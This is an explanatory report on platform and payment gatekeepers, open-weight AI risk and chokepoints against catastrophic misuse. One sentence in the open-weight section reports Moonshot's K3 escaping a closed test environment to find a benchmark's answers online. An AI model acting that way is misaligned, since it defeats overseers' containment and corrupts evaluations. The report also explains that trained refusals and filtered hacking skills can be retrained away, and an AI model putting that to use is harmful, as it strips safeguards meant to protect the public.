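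Italy's competition authority was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. In November 2025 it extended the case to the new terms, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend them while the investigation continued. Authorities seldom issue such orders before a final decision, but the Italian authority feared that the damage to competition would be irreversible by the time it finished. People get used to one assistant, and a rival that loses a year of users may never win them back. Meta called the order flawed and said it would appeal, but it exempted Italian phone numbers from the ban.

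The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that the ban appeared to abuse a dominant position and that it intended to order Meta to readmit rivals temporarily. Meta replied that people could get AI assistants from app stores, websites and many other places, so WhatsApp was not an essential route to them.

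That reply is fair for someone who already wants ChatGPT and knows where to find it. It is less convincing for a start-up, which has to persuade people to install something new, while Meta AI appears in an app they already open many times a day.

In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit general-purpose assistants in Europe for 12 months if their developers paid a fee for each message. The offer left the ban in place in most of the world. It also weakened Meta's argument about capacity, since Meta evidently could carry the traffic. A fee can still keep rivals out. At €0.05 a message, the developer of an assistant that sends a user 20 replies a day would owe Meta €1 a day for that user, which is more than most developers of free products could afford.

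### What competition law requires of platform owners

American courts have been reluctant to make platform owners open their platforms to competitors. In 2020 Epic Games added its own payment system to the game Fortnite, and Apple removed the game from the App Store. Epic sued, and in 2021 a federal judge in California rejected nearly all of its claims, accepting that Apple's control over apps helped protect users' security and privacy. Apple could keep the App Store as the only store on the iPhone, but California law required it to let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. An appeals court upheld both decisions in 2023.

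Apple complied by charging up to 27 percent on purchases made through outside links, which left developers with little reason to include such links. In April 2025 the judge found that Apple had wilfully violated her order and barred it from charging any commission on those purchases. The appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but said Apple should be able to seek some payment. Apple's guidelines now let apps in its American store link to outside payment pages.

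*Epic v. Apple* gives the travel agent's developer a chance to sell American customers a subscription more cheaply on the web. It doesn't give the developer a right to be in the store, or require Apple to let the agent work with other apps.

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes much further. It imposes duties on very large platforms, which it calls "gatekeepers", because of their size and market position, even where there is no misconduct to prevent. Apple must allow other app stores and let developers direct customers to offers outside its own store. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers do this. The duty that could matter most for agents requires owners of operating systems to give other companies access to the same features as their own services. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give rival AI services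 access to Android features that its Gemini assistant uses.

The Act still allows security checks that are necessary and proportionate. Apple inspects iPhone apps that Europeans get from other stores, but under a shorter list of rules. The pre-October version of its guidelines applied the ban on hidden features to those apps, but not the ban on pornography. Apple can therefore check them for deception without holding them to all its content standards.

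The Act also covers WhatsApp, but the duty to connect with other messaging services applies to conversations between people. The Commission therefore challenged the chatbot ban under the EU's general competition law, which requires it to prove that Meta is dominant and has abused its position. That process is slower, so both authorities turned to temporary orders.

Opening a platform has drawbacks. In 2024 Apple delayed several features in the EU, including its own AI tools, saying that the Act would force it to weaken users' privacy. Apple had an interest in making the law look bad, so its claim alone is not proof. But an assistant that can read the screen and press buttons in any app is dangerous if an attacker hijacks it, and the more companies have that access, the more likely it is that one of them will be careless.

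### Security and self-interest

Apple's and Meta's reasons for excluding a product are more believable when a rule targets a specific harm and also applies to their own products. Apple's ban on hidden features meets this standard fairly well, because an honest competitor loses nothing by telling Apple what its app does. The billing rule meets it poorly. A subscription doesn't become more dangerous when the customer pays on a website, and Apple lost money when a court made it allow such payments.

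The nudify apps weaken the stores' claims about safety but don't refute them, since without any review there would probably have been more such apps, and more malware. The 2021 ruling for Apple relied partly on the protection that review gives users, and the three senators warned that leaving Grok in place would undermine that argument. The apps found in January had earned $117 million, of which the stores' share could have been as much as $35 million. That is a tiny sum for Apple and Google, so they more likely missed the apps because they put too little effort into looking than because they wanted the money.

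Meta has the weakest case for restricting other companies' AI products. Its ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp applied regardless of how careful they were, and it exempted Meta's own. Meta justified the ban on grounds of cost, a problem it could have solved by charging rivals a reasonable price. Meta also wants its shopping agent, Muse, to enter Amazon's store without Amazon's permission, which is hard to reconcile with keeping other companies' assistants out of WhatsApp.

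## Card networks set rules for merchants and for agents that pay

Apple inspects every iPhone app before customers can download it, whereas Visa and Mastercard control the shops that take their cards mainly through banks, which the networks can fine or expel. There is good evidence that this pressure can put dishonest sellers out of business, but it has also led online stores to hide or remove games that were apparently lawful. The networks are now writing rules for AI agents that make payments.

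### How a rule reaches a merchant

A card purchase involves at least five parties: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the merchant, and the merchant's bank, known as the acquirer (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012, in *Priceless*, a study of counterfeit sellers). A payment processor such as Stripe or PayPal often stands between the merchant and the acquirer. The network's rules bind the acquirer, which must impose them on its merchants by contract.

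The rulebook Mastercard (2025) issued in June 2025 gives the network wide discretion over what merchants may sell. Rule 5.12.7 forbids any sale that is illegal or that, "in the sole discretion" of Mastercard, may damage its goodwill or reflect badly on its brand. The rule's examples include images of non-consensual sex, but it also covers anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable.

Mastercard can charge an acquirer $200,000 for each merchant that breaks this rule. If the acquirer can prove that the violation began less than 80 days before Mastercard's notice, the charge may be $2,500 a day instead. Mastercard can also order an audit at the acquirer's expense. According to LegitScript, a company that checks merchants for banks and processors, acquirers may pass these fines on. A merchant that loses its account over a violation goes into a shared database for five years, which makes it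 hard for the merchant to find another bank. By contrast, AI developers exchange only occasional tips, so a user banned by one can often sign up with another.

A network can also act against a single business. In August 2022 Mastercard (2022) directed financial institutions to stop accepting its cards at TrafficJunky, an advertising company, after a court ruling suggested that TrafficJunky was indirectly funding Pornhub. Mastercard had already barred the use of its cards on Pornhub.

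### Who pays for a disputed purchase

If a customer pays $300 by card for headphones that never arrive and the shop ignores her emails, she can complain to the bank that issued her card. That bank reverses the payment, which is called a chargeback, and recovers the $300 from the acquirer, the bank that handles the shop's card payments. The acquirer then takes the money from the shop, unless the shop can show that it delivered the headphones. Mastercard's rules forbid merchants from making customers give up their right to dispute a charge.

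If the shop has closed and its owner can't be found, the acquirer loses the $300 and pays the associated fees. Customers can often dispute a payment many months later, so an acquirer takes a risk with every new merchant. McCoy and colleagues report that a low-risk shop might pay under 2 percent of its sales for card processing, and a high-risk seller 10 percent or more. Acquirers also commonly hold back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. A seller with sales of $100,000 a month could have about $60,000 held by its acquirer, and could lose all of it after a complaint of criminal conduct.

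Chargebacks give acquirers their own reason to turn away swindlers, an incentive Kraakman thought gatekeepers often lacked. But chargebacks depend on customers complaining. Someone who knowingly buys a fake Rolex has no reason to complain, and the person harmed by an illegal video is usually not the one who paid for it. The networks' fines matter most in cases like these.

### The banks behind the spam

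In 2010, junk email advertised medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. The sellers needed web addresses, servers, suppliers and a way to take payment. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) tried to find out which of these would be hardest to replace.

Researchers collected nearly a billion web links from three months of spam, visited the sites and traced the shops to 45 sales programmes. Each programme ran its shops and paid spammers a commission. They then attempted 120 purchases from the major programmes, using a different prepaid Visa card each time. Banks authorised 76, and the company that issued the cards could see which acquirer had handled each one.

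The researchers' purchases went through only 13 acquiring banks, and three of them served the shops behind more than 95 percent of the spam. A seller could replace a web address for less than a dollar and rent a new server on demand, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to open. The researchers kept buying for another four months, and although many programmes changed banks in that time, only one new bank appeared.

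The 95 percent figure measures the volume of advertising, not sales. It also assumes that all of a programme's shops used the same bank, although the test purchases supported this with only two exceptions. The study showed that sellers depended on a few banks, but it did not show what would happen if those banks dropped them.

In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on high-risk merchants, and brand owners began making undercover purchases and reporting the sellers to the card network. The network would trace the seller's acquiring bank and tell it to act or face a fine. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes over about two years, attempting 676 purchases and completing 429. They also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

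The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows what happened when they next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

| | Drug accounts, no complaint (141) | Drug accounts, complaint (32) | Software accounts, no complaint (44) | Software accounts, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme used another account at the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
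| Programme used a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints usually forced a programme to change banks. They seem to have stopped software sales more often than drug sales, since drug programmes were no more likely to disappear after a complaint than without one. But the numbers are small, and brand owners chose which sellers to report.

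The campaign against pirated software was also more thorough than the one against drug sellers. One large software maker went after every programme that sold pirated copies and reported each new account those programmes opened. A participant on a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for pirated software. Drug sales were a larger and more profitable business.

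Leaving a bank could cost even the programmes that survived more than $1 million in held-back revenue. Some programmes began demanding photo identification to keep out undercover buyers, which also put off real customers. One affiliate complained that only about 10 percent of his orders were being completed.

Sellers also found ways around the rules. In 2010 about 90 percent of drug payments carried the correct code for the type of business. After Visa classed pharmacies as high risk, nearly 70 percent carried a false code, such as one for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Two others removed the complaining company's products but kept selling pirated software from makers that had not complained.

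Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that cutting off payments also limited services that attack websites for a fee. The evidence therefore suggests that cutting off payments is effective against criminals who sell to the public, as long as somebody keeps looking for their new accounts.

### Mastercard's rules for adult sites

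In April 2021 Mastercard announced much stricter rules for adult content. *Protecting our network, protecting you* (Verdeschi, 2021) says that banks must certify that each seller can monitor, block and remove illegal material. Sites must verify the age and identity of everyone who appears in or uploads content, review it before publication, and deal with complaints within seven working days. CCBill, a payment processor, passed the rules on to its merchants in *Mastercard Standards for Security Rules and Procedures Update*, which says they will apply from 15 October. 404 Media reports that sites must also give Mastercard temporary login details on request.

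The case for such rules is strong. A woman whose former partner uploads a video of her without her consent has no contract with the website or its bank, and the site may earn money from the video until somebody forces it to act. But the rules also burden people who have done nothing illegal. The ACLU's *How Mastercard is Endangering Sex Workers* argues that they restrict free speech and cut lawful performers' income without making the sites safer. The ACLU also complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Mastercard told 404 Media that its standards allow legal content made by consenting people. The standards may allow it, but a large website can afford to review every upload far more easily than a small one.

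### Games disappear from Steam and itch.io

On 11 July 2025, Collective Shout, a group that campaigns against the sexual objectification of women, published a letter to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies. According to 404 Media, the group asked them to stop serving platforms that host games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse. Four days later, Valve banned "certain kinds of adult content" from Steam, its large PC game store, and blamed its payment companies. On 23 July, the smaller store itch.io hid all its adult games from search.

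itch.io explained itself in *Update on NSFW content* (2025). The campaign had started over a game called *No Mercy*, which itch.io had already banned in April. Steam approves each game's page before it appears, so it could pick out particular games. itch.io lets anyone publish and has more than two million pages. It did not trust creators to have labelled their work accurately, so it hid everything marked as adult while it checked.

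The company also said it was too small to push back much. If it lost PayPal, it could no longer pay many of its creators, including makers of ordinary puzzle games. According to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025), free adult games were returning to search by 1 August, while paid ones would take longer.

Mastercard denied responsibility that day in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying that it had "not evaluated any game" or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve gave a different account in GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). It said it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly but heard only from payment processors. When Valve told them that it tried to sell only legal games, the processors rejected that answer, citing Rule 5.12.7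 and the risk to Mastercard's brand.

Both accounts could be accurate, since processors may act out of fear of what Mastercard might decide even if it never evaluates a game. But Mastercard's statement that it allows all lawful purchases is hard to reconcile with its rule, which also forbids lawful sales that might damage the brand.

The fines help explain the processors' caution. An acquirer that charges a shop 2 percent takes in $200,000 on $10 million of sales and has to share it with other companies, so a single fine could wipe out that income. Refusing one lawful game costs the acquirer almost nothing, so it has good reason to refuse anything doubtful.

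The chain also leaves game developers with nobody to appeal to. itch.io blamed its processors, Valve's processors cited Mastercard's rule, and Mastercard said it had required nothing. A fairer system would require the network to state which lawful goods it refuses to handle, and the processor to tell developers which rule their game had broken.

American regulators have started to question whether card networks can avoid responsibility for what their member banks do. In March 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. In the letter to Visa (FTC, 2026), he warned that a network may break consumer protection law if it denies people service over their political or religious views, or tolerates member banks that do. He did not mention games there, but he quoted a presidential order that also objects to cutting people off for "lawful business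 activities", which would presumably include selling most adult games.

### One purchase by a registered agent

Card rules usually assume that a person chose what to buy. Agents make it harder to establish what the cardholder agreed to, for example when a testing laboratory's agent has to buy gloves and solvent for under $600 by Friday. Mastercard, Visa and Google have each designed ways to identify a paying agent or record its user's consent.

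Mastercard's Agent Pay system requires the agent to be registered before it can spend anything. According to Digital Transactions' *Eye on Agentic Commerce*, Mastercard verifies each agent and gives it a unique identity. The agent then pays with an "agentic token", which stands in for the laboratory's card number. The shop never receives the real number, so a thief cannot steal it from the shop's database.

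Next, the employee has to show that she wants the purchase. FF News reports that Agent Pay can use a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, on the customer's device. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, records consent in digitally signed documents called mandates. If the employee is present at checkout, she signs the final basket. If she wants the agent to buy without her, she signs the conditions in advance, including the $600 limit and the Friday deadline. Any later change to the document would invalidate her signature.

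Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, has agents sign their requests to a shop's website so the shop can check that a visitor is the agent it claims to be. Perplexity's Comet lacks this kind of hard-to-fake label when it visits Amazon.

The Paypers' *Mastercard launches Agent Connect for agentic commerce* describes a newer Mastercard service in which the agent confirms taxes, shipping and delivery details before it pays. The laboratory's agent can go ahead if the total is $585, but if shipping raises it to $612, the agent has to ask the employee or find a cheaper supplier. The payment then passes through the acquirer and the network to the laboratory's bank, which can still decline it.

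If the gloves never arrive, the laboratory can dispute the payment much as the headphone buyer did. If an impostor placed the order, the lack of a valid signature supports the laboratory's complaint. It is harder to say who should pay when the agent follows its instructions but makes a poor choice. If it orders forty boxes in a size that fits nobody at the laboratory, the mandate still shows that the employee authorised gloves for under $600, and the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered. The laboratory would probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy or seek compensation from the agent's developer. Mastercard has promised a process for clarifying agents' purchases that a customer does not recognise, but this may not help a customer who recognises the purchase and does not want it.

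A spending limit also reduces the damage if an attacker hijacks the agent. A fake shop could trick the agent into paying $590 for gloves that don't exist, but not $5,900. The fake shop's acquirer might then bear the loss, so it has a reason to check new merchants carefully.

### What registration does not settle

Merchants can refuse a registered agent. Mastercard says that merchants using Agent Connect can choose which AI services they work with, so Amazon could join and still refuse Perplexity.

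Registration also gives the card network a way to stop an agent. If Mastercard withdrew an agent's registration, the agent would presumably lose its token at every shop at once. That would be useful against an agent built to commit fraud. But if a network judged agents by a rule as vague as 5.12.7, processors might refuse small developers' agents for the same reason they refused games. Published criteria and a right of appeal matter more for a network's decision than for a single shop's ban.

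An agent can still avoid the whole system by using a card the customer has already saved with a merchant. Perplexity's Assistant can pay this way on Amazon, and the card network sees an ordinary Amazon purchase. Mastercard said in September 2025 that all its American cardholders would be able to use Agent Pay by that year's holiday season. This gives customers access to registered agents, but it doesn't help Mastercard identify purchases made by unregistered ones.

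### Misuse without a card payment

Spam sellers were vulnerable because they needed thousands of strangers to pay them by card. Some AI-assisted crime has the same weakness. If the fake dating apps that used Claude charged their victims by card, for example, undercover purchases could have identified their acquirers, regardless of which company's model wrote the messages.

Much serious misuse involves no sale. The Chinese spies who used Claude Code, for example, wanted information. A card network might see a payment for an AI subscription, but the payment looks the same whether the subscriber is writing malware or doing ordinary work. If an attacker uses a stolen access key, the key's owner is billed, and someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer may pay no developer. Even people preparing a mass-casualty attack might buy nothing that a bank would find more suspicious than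 a legitimate laboratory's purchase of solvent.

Criminals can also choose other ways to be paid. An extortionist with one frightened victim can insist on cryptocurrency and explain how to buy it. The sellers that McCoy and colleagues studied couldn't pressure their customers this way. After losing their card accounts, some tried PayPal or Bitcoin, apparently without success, partly because shoppers preferred familiar payment methods and could easily buy elsewhere.

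That preference may offer less protection when software makes the payments. Financial IT's *Mastercard Launches Agent Pay for Machines to Unlock Super-Fast, Always-On Payments* (2026) describes a service for agents that buy from one another continuously, often for tiny amounts. Mastercard (2026) lists the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and OKX among the early participants. Mastercard can write rules for payments through its own service. But a cryptocurrency wallet is no less familiar to an agent than a card, so the agent's owner could have it pay through a system that no card network controls.

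## Kimi K3.1 Pro and models that anyone can run

Anthropic can ban a hacker, and a card network can have a merchant cut off, because each controls a service that the hacker or merchant needs. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up that control. On 4 November 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the time. Moonshot had tried to make the model less useful to hackers by removing cyberattack material from its training data.

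### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, an earlier open-weight model, with much more training. Most of that was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks, then removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

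Moonshot measured the effect with an internal benchmark of exploit development. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it. For each task, the agent gets the source code and the finished version of real software, such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It succeeds if it runs its own code on the target within three attempts, with protections switched on. Recently disclosed flaws are useful to attackers because many organisations are slow to install the fixes.

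The table gives Moonshot's results, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The released model fails twice as many tasks as the version trained on everything, but it keeps more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and test its own fixes already has most of the skills it needs to write an exploit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists as an open question whether removing data can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence.

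According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing a model better at hacking than any that already existed. The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months. This standard sets no fixed limit on how dangerous a published model may be. If hosted models become twice as good at hacking, it allows open-weight models to do the same.

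On Moonshot's test, however, the removal put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, so the release probably gave attackers little that they could not already download. Outsiders can test the released model, but they can't repeat Moonshot's comparison with the unfiltered version, which is unpublished. Moonshot may also have had a legal reason for caution, because China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware a week earlier.

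TechInformed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart had already tested K3 by having it attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. K3.1 Pro is probably better at such attacks, even after the removal, since it solves more than twice as many of Moonshot's exploit tasks as K3.

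### Before and after publication

For 12 days before it published the weights, Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro only through its own apps and its paid service for programmers. During that time it could watch how people used the model, ban accounts, change the safeguards or withdraw the model, as Anthropic can with Claude on its own service. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages so that a developer can discover unexpected uses while it can still respond. But Moonshot had promised at launch to publish the weights by 4 November, which left it little time to learn from the first stage.

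Moonshot still has those powers over its own service, but not over anyone else's copy. Someone who runs the model privately can leave out any filter Moonshot supplies and ignore its updates. Refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can remove them. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

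The difference is clearest when a developer discovers a fault after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. According to Constantin, Moonshot's K3 escaped from a closed test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train later models not to do this, but it cannot change the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded.

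The licence still applies after the weights are published. Moonshot AI's download page on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists a licence specific to the model. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, K3's licence placed commercial obligations on companies that sell access to the model and earn more than a set amount. Terms like these can restrain a large hosting company, which could lose its reputation, assets and customers, but they do little to stop an extortionist who secretly downloads the weights.

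### How long the knowledge stays out

A developer's choice of training data therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. A model trained to refuse a question may still contain the answer, and a little retraining can recover it. If the developer removes the relevant material before training, the model may never contain the answer.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with language models trained without material about biological threats. In nearly every comparison, the knowledge was harder to restore in these models than in models with other safeguards. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering works better as models get larger, which is encouraging for a model the size of Kimi.

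More recent work is less encouraging. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but left them about as good at everything else. However, retraining them on the missing data restored almost all of the lost ability at modest cost. The cost was higher for larger models, but still low.

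These findings are compatible, because filtering can outlast other safeguards and still be undone with few resources. It helps most when the missing material is hard to find and the attacker doesn't know how to retrain a model. Both conditions are less likely to hold for hacking than for biology, since security researchers publish many flaws and exploits, and a capable hacker is more likely to have the skills to retrain a model.

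Filtering is probably even less durable in K3.1 Pro than in the models these researchers studied. They removed the material before training started, whereas Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which already had some hacking ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that online search can restore a capability that the developer left out.

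### Who can still act

Hugging Face could take down the download page, which would make the model harder to find. But anyone who already has a copy could post it somewhere else.

The model's size is a bigger obstacle for now. The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Holding even the compressed version in memory would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Only those who can afford to buy or rent a small cluster of these chips can run the model themselves, so most people will use a company that runs it for them.

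A company that hosts an open-weight model can see its customers' prompts, filter them and ban accounts, much as Anthropic does with Claude. However, many companies can host the same model, and each sets its own rules. A customer banned by one host can look for a more lenient one and use the same model there, whereas a user banned from Claude may have to switch to a weaker model.

Someone who rents bare machines from a cloud provider also avoids the hosting company, but the cloud provider can still check the renter's identity and switch off the machines. American cloud providers alone could not keep K3.1 Pro offline, because Huawei has announced that its chips can run the model (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

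A deployer's own controls, such as the online shop's limit on refunds, also work with an open-weight model, but they don't help when the deployer is the attacker.

The services that an agent tries to use can also block it without knowing which model it runs on. A marketplace can close the account, and a bank can decline the payment. For the kind of exploit in Moonshot's test, the company under attack has the most direct remedy, which is to install the fix, because the flaws were already public. The exploit should then stop working, regardless of who wrote it or which model they used.

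### How far behind the open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first public closed model to match each major open-weight model's score on a general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day each day until a stronger open-weight model appears. Other estimates of the gap are longer, partly because they cover different models and tests.

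| Estimate | What it covers | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open-weight models before K3 | 4 to 7 months |

Epoch AI bases its estimate on an index that combines many tests. The Decoder reports the UK institute's estimate, which was 6 to 10 months at the start of 2025, and notes that K3's hacking results fit the institute's newer range. The true gap may be wider than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

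The gap limits how long the developer of a hosted model can keep an ability away from attackers. Suppose that in January a hosted model becomes the first to reliably break into a popular brand of phone, and its developer blocks requests to do so. If open-weight models are four months behind, a well-equipped criminal group can use one to break into the phones in May without anyone's permission. The block gives the phone's maker four months to find and fix the flaws, perhaps with early access to the hosted model, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners had.

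The block still has some value after May, because many would-be attackers lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves. By then the developer will probably have a newer model with abilities no open-weight model has, and restrictions on that model will matter more. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was only three points behind the leader on one popular index at launch. Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

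The gap on any one ability can differ from the average. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of coding agents, 65.7 percent to 58.2, so there may be no delay on some skills. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the public dates can also understate their lead. Delaying a release benefits defenders only if the lab helps them use the extra time.

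Developers of hosted models may also affect the gap through their own enforcement against copying. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, stopping that kind of copying would slow the development of open-weight models and keep every other restriction effective for longer.

### Freedom from one company's rules

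Open weights protect businesses from some of the problems customers of hosted models have faced. When the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, every customer lost access within hours. A business running K3 on its own machines would keep its agents running through a similar dispute between Moonshot and a government, unless the government also banned businesses from using the model. The business could also keep its prompts private, which would suit the banks and law firms that objected to Anthropic's 30-day logs.

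American companies already use Moonshot's models. Fortune (2026) reports that Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives simpler work to an earlier Kimi model. Cursor competes with Anthropic's Claude Code, so it has good reason to want a model that Anthropic can't take away, as Anthropic took Claude away from Windsurf. Price is another attraction. Willison notes that Moonshot's own service charges half as much for K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, and other hosts can compete to run it for less.

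Moonshot argues that open weights also improve security, because more organisations can check their own software, including old programs that rarely get attention. A hospital with a twenty-year-old records system could benefit if it has staff to fix what the model finds. Researchers benefit too. Casper and colleagues point out that by publishing its R1 model, DeepSeek let outsiders do safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art system without a lab's permission.

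The same independence also helps people whom a developer would have good reason to refuse. A developer that publishes weights for the hospital can't withhold them from an intelligence service. Mali's intelligence service kept its phone-tracking platform after Anthropic's ban because the platform ran on local models.

The developer still has some influence over even an honest business. The business can ignore Moonshot's later decisions about K3.1 Pro, but it starts with a model that Moonshot trained, including any tendencies or gaps left by that training. It can keep that version indefinitely, but if it wants a better one, it must wait for Moonshot or a competitor to publish it.

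## Which companies are best placed to stop catastrophic misuse

Moonshot cannot stop someone from misusing a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro on private machines, so other companies may have to. This matters most for catastrophic misuse, the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or disable critical infrastructure. For example, an AI agent could attack a water company or power grid, or a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The developers of the strongest hosted models can do a lot about both threats, as long as their models stay well ahead of the open ones. Longer-lasting protection has to come from companies that attackers cannot easily avoid. These include the operator of a targeted power grid, and could include the companies that make the DNA needed for a pathogen, if they all screened their orders.

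### An attack on a water company

Suppose someone wants an AI agent to shut off a city's water. The attacker needs a capable model, software that lets the model run commands, computers to work from, and a way into the water company's network.

An attacker can easily replace most of the companies it relies on. If one developer bans the attacker, another developer's model or an open-weight one may work instead, and free software can connect it to hacking tools. Servers are cheap to rent. Anthropic found one criminal using ten AWS servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for access keys that programmers had left in the code. A Russian espionage group kept its malware on disposable servers. But an attacker who wants to cut off a city's water cannot replace the water company, because the agent must eventually get into that company's systems.

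Models' limited abilities used to be a bigger obstacle to misuse. Until April 2026, no AI model had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have now broken into a much better defended network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to find their own.

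Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

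The test was easier for the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Despite its name, the Zero Energy network imitated the office computers of a research company, not the controls of a power station. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category.

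Even so, the low cost changes which targets are worth attacking. A criminal who must pay specialists for weeks of work will choose victims carefully. At $168 an attempt, the criminal could try a hundred small water companies for about $17,000, and would need only one to be badly defended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief*, a November 2026 announcement, that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

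### Help with making a pathogen

Someone who wants to make a dangerous pathogen needs expert knowledge, biological material, a working laboratory and the practical skill to use it. A model mainly supplies knowledge. It can explain research papers, help plan the work and suggest why something went wrong, but a person still has to do the laboratory work.

How easily people can replace the model depends on who they are. A scientist at a state laboratory already has colleagues, equipment and suppliers, so a refusal from Claude may only delay the work. The operator of the covert biology platform that Anthropic banned switched to other companies' models. A novice depends much more on the model, and a weaker model may not be good enough. Developers therefore offer the most protection against people who could not make a pathogen without AI.

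Sellers of ordinary laboratory equipment would struggle to recognise a dangerous customer, because thousands of hospitals and universities buy the same things. An order for custom DNA reveals much more, since the buyer has to specify the sequence. But if one DNA company refuses the order, the buyer can try another.

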